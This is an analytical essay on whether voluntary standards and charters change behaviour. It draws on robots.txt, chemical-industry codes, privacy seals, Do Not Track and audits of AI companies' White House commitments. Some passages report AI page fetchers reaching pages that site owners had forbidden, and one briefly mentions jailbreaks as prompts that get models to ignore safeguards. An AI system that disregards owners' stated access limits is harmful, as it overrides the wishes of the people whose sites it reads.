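| Last quarter of 2025 | AI bot page collections that bypassed robots.txt | 30% |
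| First half of 2026 | AI page fetchers that reached forbidden pages on European sites | About 15% |

The figures for 2024 and mid-2025 come from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), the 30% from Digiday, and the 2026 figure from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. They don't form a clear trend, because the 2026 figure covers only one region and one kind of bot. WIRED also reported just over 13% for the same quarter as Digiday's 30%. TollBit has a commercial interest too, since publishers who distrust robots.txt are its potential customers.

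Academic results are more mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises two studies. One found moderate compliance, with some violations by bots using a false name, and the other found that major AI crawlers generally respected the file. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put controlled files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by category of bot.

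Most of the current dispute is about *page fetchers*, which load a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. OpenAI tells site owners that they can use robots.txt to manage its training and search crawlers, but that the rules "may not apply" to its page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the request. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt.

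OpenAI's position has some basis in the original text, which defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links. A program that loads one page for one person arguably isn't a robot by that definition. But an owner who names ChatGPT-User in her file has made her wishes clear either way. TollBit takes the owner's side in its figures by counting every request for a forbidden page as a bypass.

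PPC Land also points out that a bot few site owners have named has few rules to break, so a low count of violations may only mean that the bot is obscure. In Europe, only 9% of sites forbid Anthropic's page fetcher, so that fetcher is hard to compare with ChatGPT-User.

Some website owners have stopped relying on robots.txt requests to keep crawlers out. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, announced that from 15 September 2026 newly added sites would by default block training crawlers and page fetchers from pages with advertisements. Robots.txt worked without enforcement while most crawler operators had their own reasons to comply. A charter's issuer should expect similar noncompliance if following the charter becomes expensive for signatories.

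### How participation and use support each other

*Standardization Cycles*, a 2012 paper by the organisation researchers Sebastian Botzem and Leonhard Dobusch, compares international accounting standards with Microsoft's Windows software and argues that writing a standard and spreading it feed into each other. Participation gives a standard input legitimacy, which encourages people to adopt it. Adoption produces results, and good results give the standard output legitimacy and more people a reason to take part in the next revision.

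Voluntary standards can become mandatory, as happened in accounting. Professional bodies began writing international accounting standards in 1973, when companies could easily ignore them. Since 2005 the European Union has required listed companies to use them in their group accounts, so these companies now have a strong reason to follow the drafting.

Robots.txt went through a similar cycle. It began on a mailing list with very little formal procedure, and the wider IETF review came 28 years later, when its details affected half a billion sites. This suggests that a small group can publish a charter without consulting everyone first, as long as it reopens the text when more people come to depend on it.

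The cycle can also stall if signatories don't act on a charter, because they won't learn which clauses fail and nobody will have much reason to attend the next meeting. Adoption also mainly attracts people who use the standard. Employers who adopt a code for hiring software will want to help revise it, but job applicants may still not know it exists.

### A scale of adoption

"Five hundred organisations have adopted our charter" could mean almost anything, so it helps to separate five levels:

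| Level | What has happened | Evidence needed | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | An organisation has signed or publicly supported the document | A dated list showing who authorised each signature | Signing may cost nothing |
| Citation | Papers, policies or contracts refer to it | The passages themselves | Critics cite documents too |
| Internal rule | An organisation has made it part of its own policy | The policy, the person responsible and records of its use | Staff may not know the policy or may work around it |
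| Product change | A team has built, changed or withheld something because of it | Records from before and after, and accounts from the developers | The team may have planned the change anyway |
| Outcome | The people whom the standard should protect are better off | Results compared with similar cases without the standard | Something else may have caused the improvement |

Suppose a hospital signs the campaign group's charter, which is an endorsement, and mentions it in its annual report, which is a citation. Its board then requires an outside test before anyone buys a diagnostic model, which is an internal rule. If a test shows that a model misses too many cancers and the supplier corrects the model, that is a product change. To show an outcome, the hospital would have to find that it misses fewer cancers than similar hospitals without the rule. It might instead find that it misses more,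 if the tests delay good models for a year.

An organisation can reach one level without the next. The American purchasing order was an internal rule for federal agencies, yet many of their network administrators kept running TCP/IP. PPC Land reports that adoption of llms.txt, a file meant to help language models navigate a website, rose 8.8-fold, but 97% of the files received no requests from AI systems.

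Certificates are easy to overrate. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied an AI start-up that had about ten people in development and related roles and held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. The researchers explain that such a certificate doesn't automatically make the development team aware of what the law requires of each product. It is therefore good evidence that a company has an internal rule, but weak evidence that it has changed a product.

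### What a signature is worth

A signature is informative only if companies that intend to comply are more likely to sign than companies that don't. Suppose 40 of 100 companies intend to follow a charter. If signing is free and all 100 sign, the chance that any given signatory intends to follow it is still only 40%.

Now suppose that signatories must pay for an outside audit and publish the result. Perhaps 30 of the 40 sincere companies sign, along with 6 of the other 60. The list shrinks from 100 names to 36, but about 83% of the signatories now intend to comply, up from 40%, so a signature is much better evidence of that intent.

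Even the shorter list doesn't show that the charter changed anyone's behaviour, because those 30 companies meant to comply before they signed. Bernstein and Cashore described the same pattern in private certification, where the first firms to join already nearly met the rules. To find out whether a charter has an effect, a researcher needs to know what the signatories did before they joined and what similar companies did without joining.

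A signature's meaning also depends on whether the signatory can do what the document asks. A mathematician who signs the Leiden Declaration can start disclosing her own use of AI the next day. She can't carry out its demand to regulate the AI industry, so signing that part is more like signing a petition.

### Whether a code changes developers' decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and presents it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

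The participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told 78 of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short cases about matters such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

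McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between participants who saw the code of ethics and those who didn't in any of the 11 cases, among either students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics said they would build the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. Some students might have skipped the code of ethics, so the researchers repeated the analysis without two who had apparently spent little time on it, and the result didn't change.

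This is good evidence that showing developers a code has no dramatic effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. The two groups of developers had 49 and 56 people. If opinion is split about evenly, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 27 percentage points or more. For the students, the threshold is about 35 points. The experiment would probably have missed an effect on one developer in ten, which would still make a code well worth having.

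The comparison group also makes an effect harder to find, because its members had heard that their imaginary employer valued ethics. The experiment tested what the code adds to that general appeal. Participants said only what they would do, with no manager, deadline or penalty to affect them. A company that trains its staff in the code and disciplines people who break it might get different results.

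McNamara and colleagues did find one difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had chosen to build the software, while the other students were more willing to. The researchers suggest that connecting decisions to well-known cases might work better than a code. That is worth testing, but they didn't randomize which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

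Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. Work on AI ethics still relies on their experiment, however. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites it and an interview study to support the view that industry has not effectively adopted AI ethics guidelines. One experiment with 168 people is weak evidence for such a general conclusion.

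More recent work by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggests why a rule might fail to reach a product. They held a workshop in which the start-up's team considered 14 requirements drawn from the AI Act. The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those that mainly served verification as box-ticking. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, which gave him access that outsiders rarely get but may also have influenced what his colleagues told him. If the finding holds elsewhere, the campaign group should ask hospitals to require an outside test and also explain to developers which faults the test would catch.

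### Whether wide use makes a standard legitimate

Wide use of a standard can give people a reason to comply when the benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. A developer writing a new crawler in 2005 might have thought of a better format than robots.txt, but she still had a reason to read the file, because website owners had stated their wishes only in that format. Her reason didn't depend on the format being the best, so it was content-independent in Buchanan and Keohane's sense.

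A standard's use can also be evidence of its quality if users can see the results and stop using it when they are bad, as many engineers could with TCP/IP. A company that signs a list of principles usually learns nothing about whether they work.

Critics answer that people often adopt a standard because someone powerful leaves them little choice, or because it is convenient. ARPA's contractors switched to TCP/IP to avoid losing their connection, and Chiappa's average user simply wanted to reach other people. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare says small websites must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. An owner who lets the crawlers in to stay discoverable hasn't shown that she approves of the arrangement. In Arthur's model, a standard can also win because of which adopters happened to arrive first.

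I would not discount adoption altogether on these grounds, and the critics' argument doesn't require it. Even if a dictator chose which side of the road people drive on, a driver should keep to that side because other drivers do. But that doesn't give the dictator a right to issue further rules. Similarly, crawler authors had a reason to follow robots.txt because it was widely used, but that wouldn't have given them a reason to follow a new rule from Koster that nobody used.

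Most charters don't become more useful to each member as others comply, because a hospital that tests its diagnostic models protects its patients whether or not other hospitals do the same. An important exception is when companies compete. Suppose outside testing is worth 2 to an AI company because it prevents expensive failures. Testing costs the company 4 if its rivals skip the tests and reach the market first, but only 1 if they test too. The company loses 2 by testing alone and gains 1 by testing along with everyone else. A shared charter could then help much as a technical standard does, since each company that complies makes compliance cheaper for the next. But the company would need good evidence that its rivals are testing their models, which their signatures don't provide.

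## What earlier voluntary codes achieved

When American chemical companies agreed on a common code in the late 1980s, they had no automatic evidence of each other's compliance. Nobody needs to inspect a computer for compliance with TCP/IP, because it can't connect if it breaks the rules, but a factory that breaks a pollution code runs as well as before, and often more cheaply. The same is true of a company that ignores an AI charter, so voluntary rules of conduct are a closer precedent for charters than network protocols are. Some of these rules are also old enough that researchers have measured their effects.

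### Responsible Care without outside checks

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careless firms damaged the reputations of careful ones. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy.

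King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

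Many economists expected firms to join and then do little. Other scholars thought that peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how could replace penalties. To find out, King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions that factories must report to the US government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its kind:

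relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and sector

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable firms, and their relative emissions then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have published a chart of falling pollution under the program. But non-members' emissions were falling too, and members improved no faster after 1990 than before.

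King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that members did worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement.

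Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed the industry until 2001 and reached a harsher conclusion, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that explosions damage the firm's own plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm neighbours. If so, a code can help members achieve what they already want, even without penalties.

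### What changed when auditors came in

The association later stopped relying on self-assessment. In October 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required third-party verification. The association then also required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Basta, writing in the trade press, found this progress towards mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a defence against regulation. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

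It is much less clear that certification reduced pollution. The data in both pollution studies end before certification became compulsory. The association also changed its codes and security rules at about the same time, so even a sharp fall in members' emissions would be hard to attribute to certification. The programme spread without this evidence, and Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it by 2000.

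Better evidence for outside certification comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that ISO first published in 1996. A certified organisation writes an environmental policy, sets its own targets, trains its staff and lets an outside auditor check the system. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no emission limits.

*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and legal compliance. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, their other 2005 paper, found that certified facilities also spent less time in breach of air pollution rules.

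Still, firms choose whether to seek certification. A plant that hires an energetic environmental manager may owe both its certificate and its lower emissions to her, and statistical corrections can only partly remove this bias. Pressure from regulators may also explain some of the improvement. Blackman and Guerrero (2012), in *What drives voluntary eco-certification in Mexico?*, found that a fine roughly doubled a plant's chance of obtaining ISO 14001 certification over the next three years. If such a plant then becomes cleaner, the threat of another fine may have contributed more than the certification audit.

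### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe began certifying websites in the late 1990s, selling a seal that a site could display to reassure visitors about privacy. At first a site needed only a privacy policy to qualify. TRUSTe later added requirements, some of which repeated existing law. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found little sign that the privacy certifier TRUSTe enforced its standards. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments and on users' complaints. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change at any site. It also charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, so it gave up revenue whenever it turned one away.

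Edelman used data on about half a million popular websites to find out which ones deserved trust. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new e-mail address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
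|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The certified group had only 50 untrustworthy sites, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 7%, but even 4% is clearly above 2.5%. Certified sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

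TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a seal can improve every site that buys it and still attract sites that are worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict downloads or e-mail volume, so Edelman was judging sites by what visitors probably thought the seal meant, which was more than TRUSTe had promised.

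### When a seal should lower trust

Edelman attributes the result to *adverse selection*, which occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are those with a hidden problem, and whoever makes the offer can't identify them. A badge that is easy to obtain is most useful to those with the most to hide.

Suppose a badge is worth 3 to an honest shop, which most customers trust already, and 5 to a dishonest one. If the badge costs 4 and the issuer checks nothing, only the dishonest shop buys it. At a price of 2, both buy it and customers can't use it to tell them apart. Now suppose the price stays at 2 but the issuer also inspects, and the dishonest shop would have to stop selling customers' addresses, which earns it 6. The badge would then cost the dishonest shop 8, so it doesn't buy it, while the honest shop still gains 1. A high price alone makes matters worse, because the badge has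 to cost dishonest shops more than honest ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a visitor should conclude from a seal. In terms of odds, it is:

odds that a sealed site is bad = odds that any site is bad × (share of bad sites with the seal ÷ share of good sites with the seal)

Edelman's sample contains 13,198 bad sites and 516,183 good ones, or about 26 bad sites for every 1,000 good ones. TRUSTe had certified 50 of the bad sites (0.38%) and 874 of the good ones (0.17%), so bad sites were about 2.2 times as likely as good ones to have the seal. A visitor who sees the seal should therefore raise her estimate from 26 bad sites per 1,000 good ones to about 57. This means 5.4% of certified sites were bad, as the table shows.

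As with signatures, a seal helps visitors identify good sites only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. Nearly 95% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were good, but that alone doesn't show that the seal passed this test. The same test applies to AI trust marks. A visitor who already knows a site well has better evidence than the seal and should use that.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, however, the difference could be luck. Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine wasn't statistically significant, and it was negative when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads.

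The stricter seal also stayed small, with only 631 certificates issued. It had a backlog of applications and eventually closed to new applicants. Website seals seem to face the same trade-off between strict rules and wide membership as the Forest Stewardship Council.

The quality of TRUSTe's membership declined as it grew. Edelman classed none of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% figure covers only the popular sites in his main sample.) The trend is approximate because he had to assume that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit while visitors were slow to notice. Later signatories to a charter could exploit the reputation of its famous founding signatories in the same way.

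The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe, whose approach it had once endorsed. According to the FTC's announcement of its final order (2015), TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. Bailey (2014), in *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*, explains that TRUSTe had let websites keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014) reported its chief executive's reply that the missed reviews were under 10% of the total and that most of the clients concerned got a review every other year. The FTC would have found it much harder to count the failures if TRUSTe had promised only to "take privacy seriously".

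### P3P and the word HONK

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, tried to have software do the checking. In 2002 it published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format in which websites could describe their privacy practices to browsers. A site could provide a compact policy, a string of short codes summarising how it used *cookies*, the small files that let it recognise a visitor.

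Microsoft's Internet Explorer attached a consequence to these policies. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that disclosed certain uses of personal data. But it ignored invalid codes and didn't check whether required ones were missing, so a site could avoid the block with any compact policy that left out those disclosures.

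In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact privacy policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Internet Explorer's default settings let through 98% of the faulty policies. Facebook's compact policy in 2009 was the single word HONK, and Amazon's was AMZN. Of the 391 sites that had both a TRUSTe seal and a compact policy, 134 had a faulty policy.

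Some of these errors were typing mistakes, but many sites had copied a policy that would get their cookies accepted. Microsoft recommended an invalid one on its support pages, and Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times. Another 4,360 sites used a policy published on a technical blog with the promise that it would "survive any privacy setting". That policy was formally valid, so it isn't in the error count. When the researchers examined 30 of the sites by hand, they could find no ordinary privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the other 15 had one that properly matched the code.

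P3P is often cited as an example of a standard that lacked enforcement. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for its limited adoption, while *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) also mentions its complexity and patchy browser support. The compact policies suggest a further problem, which is that Internet Explorer's enforcement gave sites a reason to publish meaningless policies. It penalised sites that published no policy or admitted to poor privacy practices, but not sites whose policies were meaningless. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, yet by 2010 the FTC had not acted against any company over a false one.

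Hospitals could repeat this mistake if they required AI suppliers to fill in a safety form but nobody checked the answers against the product, because suppliers would soon learn which answers pass.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was far simpler. Users who didn't want companies to follow them across websites changed one browser setting, and the browser then added a short signal to every request. According to LWN, Microsoft and Apple added the option to their browsers in spring 2011, and Google followed in November 2012. In February 2012 the main online advertising trade groups pledged at the White House to support the signal by the end of the year. They didn't keep the promise, according to the campaign site *Do Not Track*.

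Advertisers and browser makers disagreed about what counted as tracking and what the default setting should be. When Microsoft turned the Do Not Track signal on by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers objected that it now expressed Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. W3C's final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), states that browsers should send the signal only if the user has chosen it, as the advertisers had argued, but does not specify what a website must do on receiving it.

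MarTech's *Hulu has joined this list of major platforms* reported that by 2017 only 4 of 14 major web platforms responded to the Do Not Track signal, and those four did not always do so. W3C ended the project in January 2019 because too few companies had implemented it.

Most of the companies that adopted Do Not Track were not the ones that had to change their practices for it to work. Browser makers could easily add a setting, whereas an advertiser that honoured it gave up valuable data. Crawlers that complied with robots.txt at least gained something. Every major browser supported Do Not Track, but this showed almost nothing about whether users got the privacy they had asked for.

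A later browser signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), gives some idea of what a legal duty adds. It also tells websites about a user's choice, but California has required businesses to honour it since 2021. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, the state's 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks the law.

Even so, *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) found that only 47% of 1,092 publishers using the advertising industry's current consent system recorded an opt-out when a browser sent GPC. An earlier study had put the figure at 15% in April 2024. The law seems to have helped, though the samples differ and a recorded opt-out doesn't prove that a publisher stopped sharing the data.

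### When campaign groups share control

Companies had most of the power in these schemes. In *multi-stakeholder initiatives*, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, companies instead set standards together with civil society groups and sometimes governments. MSI Integrity, a non-profit, studied 40 international initiatives of this kind over about a decade.

MSI Integrity's 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, concludes that multi-stakeholder initiatives are not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. MSI Integrity thinks they can be useful for learning and building trust, but should not replace public regulation. It found that monitoring often failed to detect abuses and that only about 13% of the initiatives included affected people in their governing bodies. Affected people may instead be represented by groups that don't have to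 answer to them, such as a London charity speaking for plantation workers.

The report is weaker evidence on results than King and Lenox's study, because it mostly examines how initiatives work and does not compare the conduct of members with that of similar non-members. Little evidence of protection does not prove there was none, but after so many years the initiatives should have been able to produce some evidence. An AI body can't assume that adding campaigners to its board will solve the problem.

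### Which lessons carry over to AI

King's list of features shared by effective programmes fits these cases fairly well. Such programmes face pressure from campaigners or a credible threat of regulation, somebody impartial checks compliance, and members have a forum for changing the rules.

| Code | Who checked | Usual cost of a breach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The firms themselves | Embarrassment among peers | Members improved no faster than non-members |
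| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Possible loss of the certificate | Certified American facilities cut emissions more |
| TRUSTe | Mainly the sites and their users | Almost nothing | Sealed sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| P3P compact policies | The browser, for form only | Blocked cookies | A third had errors |
| Do Not Track | Nobody | Nothing | 4 of 14 major platforms responded |

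Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, but they are evidence against the popular explanation that certifiers fail because their clients pay them. ISO 14001 auditors also depend on client fees, and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, nearly as much as TRUSTe. Payment tempts certifiers to be lenient, but what they must examine before approving a client also seems to matter.

King and Lenox's example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other. It had few members, they faced less competition than chemical firms, and a powerful regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The few companies that build the most capable AI models might manage something similar if a regulator backed the scheme. The thousands of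 hospitals, banks and employers that use AI are more like the websites TRUSTe certified, because there are too many of them to watch each other.

The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to measuring results. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law already required factories to report their emissions, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable register records how many job applicants an AI system has wrongly rejected. A charter that changes nothing could therefore keep its good reputation for much longer than Responsible Care did.

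AI products also change faster than chemical plants. An auditor who inspects a plant in January will probably find much the same equipment there in December, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, add a difficulty that Do Not Track didn't have. A browser can attach a user's preference to every request it sends, but in a travel booking described by Kochar and colleagues, one agent passes the user's name and dates to a second agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only about the first, so even if that agent handles her data as promised, she may not know who else needed to make the same promise.

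## Monitoring and enforcement of AI commitments

Users usually can't tell whether a company kept a promise, even when they know which company made it. If an AI developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, users see the finished chatbot but not the tests. Someone else has to check for them, and the developer needs a reason to care about the result.

Enforcing a commitment takes several steps, and the commitment can fail at any of them. The penalty, which is often all people mean by "enforcement", comes near the end. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of 54 AI declarations, distinguishes three tiers of enforceability: declarative, procedural and institutionalised. Dividing enforcement more finely than this makes it easier to see where a particular commitment fails.

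### The steps of enforcement

Suppose a developer promises to let outsiders test each new model before release.

| Step | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable promise | "Two outside laboratories will test each model for at least four weeks" | The company can call almost anything a test |
| Disclosure | The company names the laboratories and publishes the dates | Outsiders can't tell a broken promise from one kept in private |
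| Independent check | Somebody the company doesn't control compares the dates with the promise | The company marks its own work |
| Finding | The checker publishes a verdict on the company by name | Critics have suspicions that the company never has to answer |
| Consequence | The company loses money, staff, customers or the right to sell | The company reads the verdict and carries on |
| Limits on revision | The company gives notice and reasons, and keeps the old text online | The company cuts four weeks to one just before it would have missed the target |

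Weaknesses in these steps multiply. Suppose outsiders see enough to suspect half of all breaches, somebody investigates half of those, 80% of investigations reach a clear finding, and half of the findings lead to a penalty. A breach then leads to a penalty only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10% of the time. If skipping the tests saves $10 million, a company that cares only about money will skip them unless the penalty is above $100 million. If the company disclosed enough for outsiders to suspect every breach, which can take as little as publishing a few dates, the chance of a penalty would double to 20% and the threshold would fall to $50 million.

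### What 16 companies promised the White House

The most thorough check of AI companies' promises so far covers eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The administration had asked for the commitments, but no law required the companies to keep them.

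Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 and excluding leaks and news reports. A company got 1 if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

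The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with 4 (13%). The averages for each commitment were very uneven:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack models to find their faults ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
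| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting them. (The conference version by Wang and colleagues gives 17% for this commitment in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure can't be right, because five companies with at most two points each could not reach it.)

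The best and worst averages are hard to compare. Companies that make no audio or images got full credit on the indicators for marking them, but companies that largely don't develop models could score zero for not showing how they protect model weights. Without the indicators on marking, the overall average would fall from 52% to 46%.

### How to turn a vague promise into indicators

The seventh commitment shows how much interpretation the scoring needed. Companies promised "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", and managing AI's risks proactively. Wang and colleagues turned this into four indicators, one for each of the first four promises.

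To score trust and safety teams, Wang and colleagues asked whether a company identified such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point. The other three indicators are so broad that one constructive step was enough, and companies earned 33 of the 48 available points. Wang and colleagues credited good steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague mean much.

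A promise such as "The head of the safety team can delay any release, and we will publish how often she has done so" would have been no longer than the original and left much less to argue about.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. Two people who each gave out points at random about half the time would agree on roughly half the pairs, so the researchers' agreement corrected for chance was only about 0.5, compared with the 0.71 that Gornet and colleagues reached. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores, so the published scores were checked more carefully than those from the first round. Still, a customer has little chance of reliably judging whether a company kept its word if two researchers with a written method often disagree about it.

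### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. But each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

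Asking companies directly doesn't settle whether they have kept their commitments either. In the winter of 2024–25 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories to account for each numbered commitment. Schrantz (2025), who answered for Amazon, described how the company encrypts its customers' data but not how it protects its own model weights. She also cited Amazon's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign of its commitment to managing risk. Google addressed the commitments one by one, but under the promise to share information about risks it listed its contribution to a government project that gives researchers access to AI resources. Supporting that project is worthwhile, but it is not the same as warning rivals about a fault.

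A high score can also overstate how well a company has kept a promise. A year after the first promises, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting faults but excluded *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that such a scheme arguably complied because the promise was loosely worded. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks for this commitment.

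The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the commitments. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies have always advertised that. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 42.5%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the early group's business better, as with the first firms to join forestry certification. Nobody recorded the companies' practices before July 2023, which would have been necessary to measure the commitments' effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they have changed.

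### Who delivered after Seoul

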